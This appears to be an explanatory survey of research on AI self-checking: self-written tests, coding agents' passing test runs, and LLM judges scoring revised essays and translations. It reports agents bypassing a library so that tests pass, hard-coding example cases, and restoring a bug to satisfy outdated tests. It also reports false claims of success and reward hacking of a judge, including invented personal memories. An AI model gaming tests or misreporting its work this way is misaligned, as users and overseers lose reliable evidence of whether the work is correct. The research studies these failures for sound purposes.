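Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first programs were correct for 146 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. Revising them with detailed feedback from true tests raised that number to 155, while revising them with the same kind of feedback from tests the model wrote itself lowered it to 130. The revisions based on the model's own tests must have broken at least 16 correct programs, and more if they also fixed some incorrect ones.

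The true tests were an oracle check, so those gains are not available in practice. Reflexion, an earlier method, used both kinds of test. Its feedback came from self-written tests, but Chen and colleagues point out that it used hidden tests to choose which programs to repair. This protected correct programs from unnecessary changes, as the answer key did in the arithmetic experiments.

### Why right programs fail

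About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were right. But a program has to pass all ten tests, and only 59% of the test suites were free of wrong outputs. (If the errors had been spread evenly, only about a third would have been, so they were concentrated on certain problems.)

These figures imply that the check rejected at least 47 correct programs. Of the 164 test suites, 67 contained a wrong expected output, but only 20 of GPT-4o's first programs were wrong. At least 47 faulty suites were therefore paired with a correct program, which would fail. The check could have caught at most 20 wrong programs. At most 71% of the first programs passed, although 88% were correct. In most of the pipelines discussed so far, the internal pass rate was higher than accuracy, but here it starts well below.

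In one example, the task was to write a function that returns the position of the last item in a list that is smaller than the item before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but one of its tests expected 1 where the correct answer was 4. After seeing the failed test, the model reinterpreted the problem and made the program incorrect.

This also explains why detailed feedback did more harm than a bare "wrong". A model told only that something failed may recheck the program without changing its logic, but a wrong expected output gives it a specific wrong target. With true tests, details usually helped more than the bare message.

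When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10, the share of test suites with no wrong expected outputs fell from 59% to 48%, and accuracy after one round was slightly lower. Extra tests catch more errors when their expected outputs are right, but each test with a wrong expected output can fail a correct program.

### When a failed test more often means a real bug

GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench, where the bare message raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 49.1%. That is 14 more correct programs, 12 of them for medium-difficulty problems.

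Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the first program is wrong. Suppose a test suite rejects 40% of correct programs and 80% of incorrect ones. If 88 of 100 programs are correct, the suite rejects about 35 correct programs and 10 incorrect ones, so about one rejection in five is justified. If only 46 are correct, the same suite rejects about 18 correct programs and 43 incorrect ones, so 70% of rejections are justified.

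The paper almost certainly swaps two terms when it says that on LiveCodeBench "false negatives are more than true negatives", which would mean that more correct programs than incorrect ones failed the tests. It has just said the same of HumanEval and MBPP, and it introduces LiveCodeBench as a contrast. The next sentence also explains why failures on LiveCodeBench are more likely to be justified.

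This explanation is incomplete, because Llama and Qwen had even more wrong programs on LiveCodeBench and still lost accuracy. Rejecting a wrong program helps only if the model can then fix it. With the bare message, Llama's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.8% on the easy problems and rose only 0.6 points on the medium ones.

### Execution traces without a verdict

The last column of the table gives results for a variant that doesn't show the model the expected outputs, so wrong ones can't mislead it. Software divides the program into short blocks, runs it on the test inputs and records the values of the variables before and after each block. The model reads this trace and judges whether the program is right. In the example above, GPT-4o read the trace and kept its correct program.

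This variant avoided most of the harm, but the gains were small. On HumanEval+, the change ranged from one more correct program to three fewer. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved, by two to seven programs out of 450. The largest gain was GPT-4o's on MBPP+, ten programs out of 378. GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench with only the message from its own tests than with traces, although Chen and colleagues conclude that traces consistently outperform test results.

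### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Self-written tests can also accept wrong programs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Coding Triangle*, using problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When it wrote only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, they passed at most 5% more often. Most of the excess therefore came from the expected outputs the model wrote. Some programs passed the model's tests even on the hardest problems, where none of its solutions were correct.

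A wrong program can pass a wrong test if both come from the same misreading. If a model takes "between 1 and 10" to exclude 10, its program will leave out 10 and its test will count that as correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, a term from research on whether independently written programs fail on the same inputs. According to the paper, having a second agent write the tests reduces the risk only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code.

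In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that models detected significantly fewer faults when they wrote tests after seeing faulty code than when they wrote them independently.

It is less clear that a model's tests are especially likely to miss its own mistakes. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models repair programs after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite, and checked each model's repairs with test inputs from all four. A model's own inputs worked no worse than those from other models, and the strongest model's inputs worked best. This comparison covered only 21 tasks, and the researchers planned it after seeing other results. They also got the expected outputs by running the old program on the old software, so the models couldn't introduce wrong ones. The finding is therefore compatible with *Coding Triangle*, where the problems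 came mainly from the outputs.

### Scoring the tests as well as the programs

A useful test needs both an input that exposes the bug and the correct expected output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. The attack rate is the share of tests whose input makes the faulty program return something different from a correct program. Output accuracy is the share of tests whose expected output is correct.

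Their example is a function that should return the next palindrome after a given number but works only for multiples of 10. A test that expects 121 for input 120 and a test that expects 131 for input 123 are both accurate, but only the second exposes the bug.

The researchers collected 170 MBPP+ programs with subtle bugs, each program passing between 50% and 95% of the hidden tests. They compared tests written from the task description alone with tests from a model that saw the faulty program and had to make it fail. They also trained models to write better tests, using a method they call UTGen. To create the training data, they had a model introduce bugs into correct programs, kept inputs for which the two versions gave different outputs, and used the correct version's outputs as the expected ones.

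| Model and source of tests | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | | |
| No tests, self-criticism only | – | – | – | 16.5% |
| Description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 17.1% |
| Asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 24.1% |
| UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% | 29.4% |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | | | | |
| No tests, self-criticism only | – | – | – | 32.9% |
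| Description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% | 22.9% |
| Asked to break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 40.6% |
| UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% | 45.3% |

When asked to break the program, the smaller model wrote inputs that exposed more bugs, but it was worse at working out the right outputs for them. The larger model repaired fewer programs with tests written from the description than with no tests, probably because about three-quarters of those tests missed the bug and many faulty programs therefore passed and left the repair loop.

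The repair loop has two safeguards against bad tests. For each input, the model works out the expected output eight times, and the loop discards the test unless one answer gets more than half the votes. The loop also keeps a repair only if the new program passes more of the generated tests than the old one. Qwen2.5 7B with UTGen repaired 37.5% of a larger set of 325 faulty programs. It repaired 26.2% without the vote and 34.4% without the second safeguard.

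Every program in these experiments was faulty at the start, so the last column is a correction rate. The experiments don't measure how often the loop would break a correct program, which was the main problem in Chen and colleagues' study. A separate experiment avoids that risk by using tests to choose between programs without revising them. Qwen2.5 7B wrote ten programs for each HumanEval+ problem, and the researchers picked the one that passed the most UTGen tests. This raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.0%. A few wrong tests do less harm here, because a program doesn't have to pass all of them.

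### What the task description leaves out

Even a perfect test writer can't test for behaviour that the description doesn't specify. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to derive a limit on what repeated testing can achieve.

They divide the reward for a program into an observable part, the share of the model's own tests it passes, and a hidden part, which is whatever must be added to get true correctness. They assume that the model picks each new attempt with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far (a strategy known as Thompson sampling). The average shortfall from the best possible program over T rounds is then at most

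β√(Γ / T) + Δ

Γ measures how much the model still has to learn from running code, such as how a library behaves. β depends on the number of possible answers. If Γ levels off, the first term shrinks with more rounds. Δ is the loss from ambiguity in the description, and it stays the same however many tests the model runs.

The researchers estimated Δ by comparing feedback from true tests with feedback from the model's own tests after ten rounds. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B. The figures for its own tests come from subtracting the reported gap.

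| Problem set | Single program | True tests | Own tests | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard (many software libraries) | 27.4% | 63.8% | 33.1% | 30.7 points |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum computing) | 52.7% | 72.3% | 56.2% | 16.1 points |
| LeetCodeDataset (puzzles) | 18.6% | 72.1% | about 72% | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs, but the descriptions in the other two sets don't. On the quantum problems, the model got better at passing its own tests over the ten rounds, but accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. When the researchers added examples and a summary of the hidden tests to those descriptions, accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The added information came from the ground truth, but in practice a user could supply a few examples of what the program should do.

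The gain on LeetCode may be large partly because GPT-OSS-120B started with low accuracy, solving 69.1% of the problems with a single program.

The gap probably reflects more than ambiguity. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 were given the same descriptions as Qwen3, yet they improved a great deal with true tests and hardly at all with their own. Accuracy estimates based on their own tests were also further off. Menet and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the models' tests, so some of the loss that the formula treats as unavoidable must depend on the model.

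They also propose estimating Δ without reference tests, by measuring how often two programs from the last few rounds behave differently. This gave 27.1 points on BigCodeBenchHard and 11.7 on the quantum problems, a few points below the estimates from true tests. A developer could use a high value as a signal to ask the user what the program should do.

### Tests from newer models

Current coding agents write very good tests when they have a correct solution to supply the outputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gave five agents contest problems, each with one reference solution. On the logic bugs that official tests catch, every agent came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests. Together, the agents found at least 906 wrong programs that the official tests had accepted, out of 20,375.

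Without a reference solution, expected outputs are still the weakest part of the tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote test suites for the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and only 34 of the suites accepted the standard solution. Most of the others ran normally but required behaviour that the problem description didn't. Larger models have the same difficulty on longer tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that suites by Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and two other 2026 models accepted correct human-written changes to whole repositories only 30% to 56% of the time.

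Some newer methods repair the tests along with the programs. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a pool of programs and a pool of tests, then runs every program on every test. A test that many programs pass probably has the right expected output, and a program that passes many tests is probably right. The method repeatedly replaces programs that fail every test, rewrites tests that only a few programs pass, and repairs programs that fail a widely passed test. With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3% and the accuracy of the selected program from 22.1% to 33.2%.

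The rise in test accuracy may overstate how much the check improved. The loop also replaces tests that no program passes, and some of those may be correct tests that expose a bug shared by the whole pool. The loop stops early if every program passes every test, so the internal pass rate at that point is 100% by design.

Better models also leave errors that are harder to test for. One part of *Accepted but Wrong* examines whole programs written by models that were wrong but ran without errors on a typical input. Adding one input based on the software's release notes cut the share accepted from 52% to 11% for the small open model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote few wrong programs.

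## Coding agents that stop when their own tests pass

A coding agent works on a whole software project, whereas each problem in a benchmark such as HumanEval requires only a single function. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands and decides when the work is finished. Most agents run tests before they stop, so a passing test run serves as the pipeline's check. In a large experiment by the Chinese technology company Tencent, the agents' last test run passed in 73.8% of attempts. Of those attempts, 52.7% were correct, barely above the 50.4% rate for all attempts.

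### A feature built in stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages, following the order in which developers extended it. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds a command that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets jobs use files. The second command calls the first, so a mistake in the first stage can make the second fail too.

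At each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour and a list of the names, parameters and error messages the code must use. It can run the project's existing tests and write its own. When it stops, hidden tests check that the new behaviour is correct and that older behaviour still works. The agent never learns the results, and the next stage starts from the code it left.

Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and an unreleased Tencent model, attempted all 263 stages. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but finished with a fully working feature in 28.5%. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

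### What a passing test run predicts

Wang and colleagues compared the last test run in each attempt with the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and may be off by one or two.

| Agent's last test run | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 1,023 | 918 (false passes) |
| **Failed** | 166 (false alarms) | 201 |
| **Not run, or no clear result** | 137 | 185 |

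Excluding the last row, 86% of correct attempts and 82% of wrong ones passed the agents' own tests. These rates are so close that the check is almost useless. According to the retry formula, using it to choose among fresh attempts would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point, however many attempts the pipeline made.

The next table shows six of the ten agents.

| Agent | Own tests passed | Right, all stages | Right when own tests passed | Right when own tests failed |
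|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 56.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.4% | 49.6% | 20.0% (under 20 stages) |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 40.3% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| **All ten** | **73.8%** | **50.4%** | **52.7%** | **45.2%** |

Ranking these agents by how often their own tests passed would put Gemini 3.8 Flash above Claude Opus 5.5, even though Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code far more often. Claude Opus 5.5's code was almost equally likely to be correct whether its last test run passed or failed.

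An easy stage could produce both correct code and passing tests. To control for this, Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, using the 161 stages where some agents ended with passing tests and others with failing ones. On average, 52.9% of the agents with passing tests and 47.9% of those with failing tests had correct code, so the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 5. This comparison keeps the requirements and hidden tests the same, but it doesn't control for differences between agents or in the code they had already written. The paper gives no margin of error for the 5-point gap, and only 367 attempts ended with failing tests, so the true gap could easily be somewhat larger or smaller.

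How agents decide when to stop probably explains part of this result. An agent usually keeps editing until its tests pass. It seldom stops with a failing test unless it has judged the failure unimportant, and that judgment is sometimes right. The final test result therefore partly reflects the agent's own assessment of its work.

Cuadron and Gupta found the same pattern on smaller tasks. They gave ten models 280 sequences of 20 requests each, taken from Python projects, and started a new conversation for every request. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, so a passing run was almost no help in identifying which submissions were wrong. The agents' pass rate would still have been a fair estimate of accuracy here, because most of the work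 was right.

### Errors carried into the next stage

In the Tencent experiment, agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. The gap was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage (72.6% against 29.0%), so differences in difficulty between features don't fully explain it. Errors from earlier stages caused or contributed to 72.9% of the failures after the first stage.

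The published counts imply that the agents' own tests passed in a little over 70% of the stages that followed a failure, about the same as in other stages. But the share of passes that were false rose from 28.7% after a successful stage to 75.5% after a failed one.

False passes were more common after a failed stage mainly because more of the code was wrong, not because the tests got worse. After a successful stage, 70.2% of all attempts were right, compared with 71.3% of those that passed their tests. After a failed stage, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. In both cases, passing the tests was weak evidence that the code was right.

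Agents rarely retested earlier stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so finding errors was harder than fixing them.

Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of inherited errors more directly. They had three models attempt the same requests twice, starting once from code that contained the model's own undetected mistake and once from the original developers' code. The models' failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points higher when they started from the code with the mistake, although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

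They also tested whether agents could repair failed work. After a failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one round to make repairs. Five models fixed between 29% and 45% of their failures. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. In the main benchmark, sending the message after every failed request raised the average share of sequences that ended with fully working code from 51% to 59%.

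The message was an oracle check because it depended on the hidden tests, but the researchers also made it unreliable by randomly rejecting correct submissions from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The unnecessary repairs broke working code about 2% of the time, a much lower corruption rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when it revised short programs to satisfy its own faulty tests. For agents like these, a false alarm usually adds little more than an extra round, while a false pass can spoil the work on later requests.

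A second agent can't easily replace the hidden tests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked each of the ten models to review finished code, seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

### Tests that cover the requirements but miss the fault

Some, but not all, of the false passes came from requirements that the agents forgot to test. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's tests covered every requirement in the description, and 54.9% of those stages were right. When the tests covered only some requirements, 42.1% were right. When compared within the same stage of the same task, the figures were 50.4% and 38.5%. Test coverage therefore predicted success better than whether the tests passed.

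But 45% of the stages with full coverage still failed. As with short programs, a test can cover the right behaviour but check for the wrong result. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages where the agent started from sound code, tested every requirement and finished with its own tests passing, but failed the hidden tests. In 54% of these, the agent had misread the description or got the logic wrong, and in 24% it had missed a case or finished only part of the work.

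A test can also have a correct expected result but be too weak to catch any errors. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for existing code. The researchers ran the tests on the working code, then again after replacing it with a version that does nothing. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

In one task, the code applies a user's rules to incoming email. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for messages the program has already seen, which expected a result of zero, no actions taken and two messages still in the mailbox. Working code passes this test, but so does code that does nothing. The reference tests used rules that mark messages as read, delete them or move them, so code that does nothing failed.

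Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly among the strongest models. The agents wrote many tests of what the code should do, but rarely tested what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, met all the requirements in 44% of the test-writing tasks. That score also depends on a language model's judgement of whether the tests covered everything they should.

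### Failing tests that agents dismiss

In the Tencent experiment, 367 attempts ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. This is easy to check by running the same test on the code as it was at the start of the stage, but the agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

The explanation may often have been true, since 45.2% of the attempts that ended with failing tests were correct. But after the first stage, even the check on the starting code would not settle the question, because that code includes the agent's earlier work. A test that was already failing may be failing because of a mistake the agent made in an earlier stage.

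A test that was already failing before the agent started can also be outdated. Cuadron and Gupta describe a case where Claude Fable 5 had correctly changed how a Python library writes out named blocks of text, leaving out a colon, but the project's visible tests still expected the colon. Two requests later, in a new conversation, someone asked the agent to add a different function. It saw two visible tests fail and confirmed that they had also failed before it started. It then put the colon back to make them pass. This brought the visible pass rate to 100%, with all 87 tests passing, but broke two features that had been correct.

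### Labels, tools and hidden tests

Language models assigned many of the labels behind the Tencent results, including whether the last test run had passed. Three models read every attempt and voted, and one of them, the Tencent model, was also one of the ten agents. The first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the votes and agreed with 91% of the labels for the last test result. Labelling errors would make a real difference in accuracy between passing and failing runs look smaller, but probably not by much. If the models had wrongly labelled 5% of passing runs as failing, the corrected accuracy for failing runs would be about 42% instead of the reported 45.2%.

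Nine of the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, so a difference between two agents may come from the model, the tool or the combination. This affects the ranking more than the main finding. Cuadron and Gupta tried four models with three other sets of tools, and none of the models completed more sequences with them.

Hidden tests can also be faulty, which can make correct code look like a false pass. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, a judge model confirmed that a hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it in 795 of 4,787 failures (about 17%). Wang and colleagues removed seven of 100 candidate tasks because of defects, five of them because whole-feature tests required behaviour that the descriptions never mentioned. They then checked the rest by hand and kept 73.

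They also examined 60 of the false passes in which the agent had started from sound code and tested every requirement. In 46, the first expectation to fail in the hidden test was in the descriptions or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. This suggests that the hidden tests were mostly fair, although one author made all 60 judgements.

Some attempts, however, failed because the hidden tests wouldn't compile with the agent's code, often because a name was missing. About a quarter of the missing names appeared in neither the current description nor an earlier one, so the agent had to find them in the project or guess them. Agents compared on the same stage all face the same faulty tests, but a test that rejects all correct code would still narrow the gap between the two groups.

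### When the external tests are incomplete

Even fair hidden tests cover only part of what a project needs. Maintainers often ask for more than working code before accepting a change, for example that the change doesn't break programs written for the previous version. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected such requests from real code reviews and built 303 repair tasks around them. Each task has one set of tests for the repair and another for the reviewer's requirement.

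In one task, a program should raise an error when a user tries to export an unsupported data type. The first test checks that it raises the error, and the second checks that the error message names the data type. Four models attempted every task, and the prompt stated both requirements. Of the 644 repairs that passed the first set of tests, 221 (34%) failed the second. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the share was 30%.

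The researchers also ran every task without telling the models about the reviewer's requirement. The counts for that version follow from the published rates.

| Out of 1,212 attempts | Requirement not mentioned | Requirement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the repair tests | 706 | 644 |
| Also met the reviewer's requirement | 360 | 423 |
| Passed the repair tests only | 346 | 221 |

With the extra instruction, 62 fewer repairs passed the repair tests, but 63 more met both requirements. Someone who ran only the repair tests would therefore have wrongly concluded that the instruction did harm. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so the exact differences are uncertain.

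He and colleagues deliberately chose requirements that a natural repair could miss and had an AI agent insert the bugs into the projects, so the 34% does not estimate how often maintainers would reject an agent's work. The experiment does show that even GPT-5.5 often failed to follow a requirement stated in its prompt.

The gap can widen when agents can run the external tests while they work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of parts that other programmers can reuse. Both agents were GitHub Copilot, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. Such tests can't run on a library alone, so they run on a small demonstration app that is supposed to use it.

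In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed but couldn't read the tests' code. The researchers then checked whether the app really used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid.

| Use of the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the app bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
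| Access, but never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Ran them while working | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |

In those seven runs, the agent had written at least one of the four functions directly into the demonstration app. The library either had its own unused version or had none. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two runs with perfect scores. All 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, but 12 of the 29 failed in the Claude run, as they should.

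Once an agent can run the tests, they become part of its own check, and its score is an internal pass rate. For a programmer who wanted to reuse the library, some of the incomplete libraries would have been more useful than a run that scored 222 without a working library. However, test access helped in some cases. In four of its six runs with the tests, Claude scored 222 and the app used the library for all four functions. Without the tests, Claude's best score was 189.

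The prompt may also matter. Both Claude runs that bypassed the library used a looser prompt, which left out a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run where it used the tests, under both prompts. These are only 18 runs on a single task, so they can't show how common the problem is.

### Claims of success

An agent usually writes a short report when it finishes, and a user who doesn't inspect the code may have no other evidence of whether the work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta compared 300 failed submissions with 300 successful ones from five models. The agents claimed success in 79% of the failed submissions and 70% of the successful ones, so a claim of success did not indicate that the work was correct. The difference came mostly from Claude Fable 5, which often finished successful work without comment. Without that model, the difference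 could be due to chance.

In 61% of the failed submissions, the agent's last test run before it claimed success had passed. Such an agent may be reporting its evidence accurately and still be wrong, because the evidence is poor.

Other claims contradicted what the agent had built. In one run by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reported that it had rebuilt the table with standalone parts and that 222 tests had passed. The test count was nearly right (the researchers recorded 221 passes), but all the code was in a single file of 1,758 lines and there was no library.

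Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, looked systematically for cases where coding agents did well on the tests they could see but poorly on hidden ones. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. For each agent built from scratch, the builder had two example cases to practise on, and the researchers tested the result on six hidden cases. In 11 runs, the finished agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One builder had written the two example cases directly into its agent's code.

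The researchers then compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work, including the feedback they had received. The records contradicted 9 of 61 reports, or about 15%. A report could be wrong without contradicting the records, since a builder that did well on the examples could claim complete success in good faith. All nine contradicted reports claimed that the work was complete, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure contradicted the records.

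## Essays revised to please a model judge

Essays have no equivalent of the hidden tests that show whether a program works, so pipelines that revise prose usually rely on an LLM judge, and researchers have to compare its scores with those of human readers. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Over five rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 gave its own essays rising scores, while the scores from human readers stalled and then fell.

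### One model as author and judge

The experiment began with 23 personal essays from 2019, before students had chatbots to help them. In each round, a judge criticized and scored the essay, and an author rewrote it in response. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both roles with different prompts.

The judge scored style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation) from 1 to 10, then gave an overall score. The human raters used the same rubric, so different instructions can't explain a gap between their scores and the judge's. Pan and colleagues hired 23 raters with a background in the humanities, and three of them scored each version. Each model revised each essay in four separate runs, and no rater scored two versions from the same run, which made it harder for raters to reward an essay just for having improved.

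Unlike this loop, many others have a pass mark. *R2-Write* (2026), which uses a writer and a judge to create training data, stops revising once an answer reaches set scores, such as 8 out of 10 for general quality, or after three rounds. In such a loop, an inflated score can let through an answer that should have failed.

### What the judge rewarded

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. With revision, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores dropped in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other three items, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in later rounds.

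The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged in the middle rounds but rose later. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

One essay in the published transcripts is about a student who learns to lead a choral-speaking team and ends with a joke about the team finishing in the top three. Feedback from GPT-3.5 as judge called for more reflection. By the fourth revision, GPT-3.5 as author had cut the joke and added general remarks about an "empathetic and inclusive approach", and the score for depth had risen from 6 to 9.

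In another transcript, GPT-4 revised a short essay of advice about happiness. The judge asked for personal examples, so the author invented a lonely semester at college and then a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge praised both stories and gave the essay 10 for every item. Invented memories would be a serious fault in a real application, but a rater who saw only one version could not have known they were invented, so even the human scores used as ground truth here would probably not reflect the fault.

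### The same judge without the history

Pan and colleagues tested whether the scores were inflated simply because GPT-3.5 is a poor judge of essays. They had the same model score every version again with the same rubric. This offline judge scored one essay at a time, with no record of earlier rounds, and the model writing the essays never received its comments. Its scores for GPT-3.5's essays stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could score these essays reasonably well outside the loop.

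Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, with 23 essays in each setting.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

Their explanation is that an author and judge built on the same model, reading the same history, misread the rubric in the same way and drift towards essays that both overrate. The offline judge counts against this explanation, because it was the same model and did not overrate the essays. At least part of the inflation must have come from the history in the judge's prompt. The judge may, for example, give credit for a revision that follows its earlier criticism. But that would produce a gap whenever the judge saw earlier rounds,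 and in two such settings the gap was not significant.

The evidence for the effect of shared history is also fairly weak. Finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not establish that the two settings differ, especially with so few essays. The offline comparison is the firmer result, and it is easy to repeat. A developer can rescore the outputs in fresh sessions and check whether the improvement remains.

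The experiment has other limits. Essay quality is subjective, and the paper gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed. The author and judge were always the same model, so the results can't separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of a shared history. The prompts also told the judge to suggest improvements even to good essays and told the author to make real edits, so even an essay that needed no changes would be revised.

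### A noisy judge and a biased one

In the choral-speaking transcript, GPT-3.5 ignored that instruction once and returned its essay unchanged. As judge, it had given the text 9 for detail, and one round later it gave the same text 7. Such random errors are less harmful than errors that depend on what the author writes. A simple model shows the difference:

score = q + bx + e

Here q is the essay's true quality and e is a random error that averages zero. The judge overrates some feature of the text, such as flowery metaphors, by b points per unit, and x is how much of that feature the essay has.

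If b is zero, the judge is merely noisy. Its average score over many essays matches their average quality, as long as the pipeline returns the last version. If the pipeline instead returns the version with the highest score, it tends to pick one that the judge scored too high. With six equally good versions and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score is on average about 1.3 points too high. Scoring the chosen version again and using only the new score removes this inflation.

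Suppose the judge overrates an essay by b points for each metaphor, and each metaphor makes the essay c points worse for readers. Adding one then changes the score by b − c, so the score rises while quality falls whenever b is larger than c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, five metaphors raise the score by 1.5 points and make the essay 1 point worse. Scoring the essay again doesn't remove the error, because the metaphors that cause it are still in the text.

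Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, where a model learns during training to exploit flaws in the measure used to reward it. Pan and colleagues did no training in their experiment, but the model writing the essays revised them using the judge's comments, which showed what would raise the score.

This makes revision riskier than independent retries. In the retry formula for puzzles and plans, extra attempts at a given problem did not make a passing output less reliable. When each attempt is revised using the judge's feedback on the previous one, essays that pass later can be less reliable than those that pass early. For the same reason, a statistical correction based on the judge's error rate for first drafts may be wrong for revised ones.

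### Translations that improved only by the model's own score

Xu, Zhu and colleagues had found a similar gap in translation earlier in 2024, in *Pride and Prejudice*. Six models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, criticised their own translations and revised them for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a revision only if the model gave it a better score than the previous version, so the model's own scores could not fall.

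Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as a sentence about four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still referred to rats and still contained the contradiction. GPT-4 had mainly changed phrases, such as "At this point" to "Presently". It now scored the translation 0, while the human score was still −11.

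A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before revision and 50 after ten rounds. The table shows how many points higher the models' own scores were than the student's, on average.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. Only one person annotated them, but an automatic measure that compares translations with reference versions also showed no improvement. The revised text became more fluent according to another automatic measure, much as grammar improved in the essays.

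Choosing among translations without revising them also inflated the scores. When Llama 2 7B scored candidate translations and kept the one it rated highest, it overrated that translation by 8.8 points with one candidate and by 20.9 points with 32. Noise in the model's scoring would produce some of this increase, and bias would add to it.

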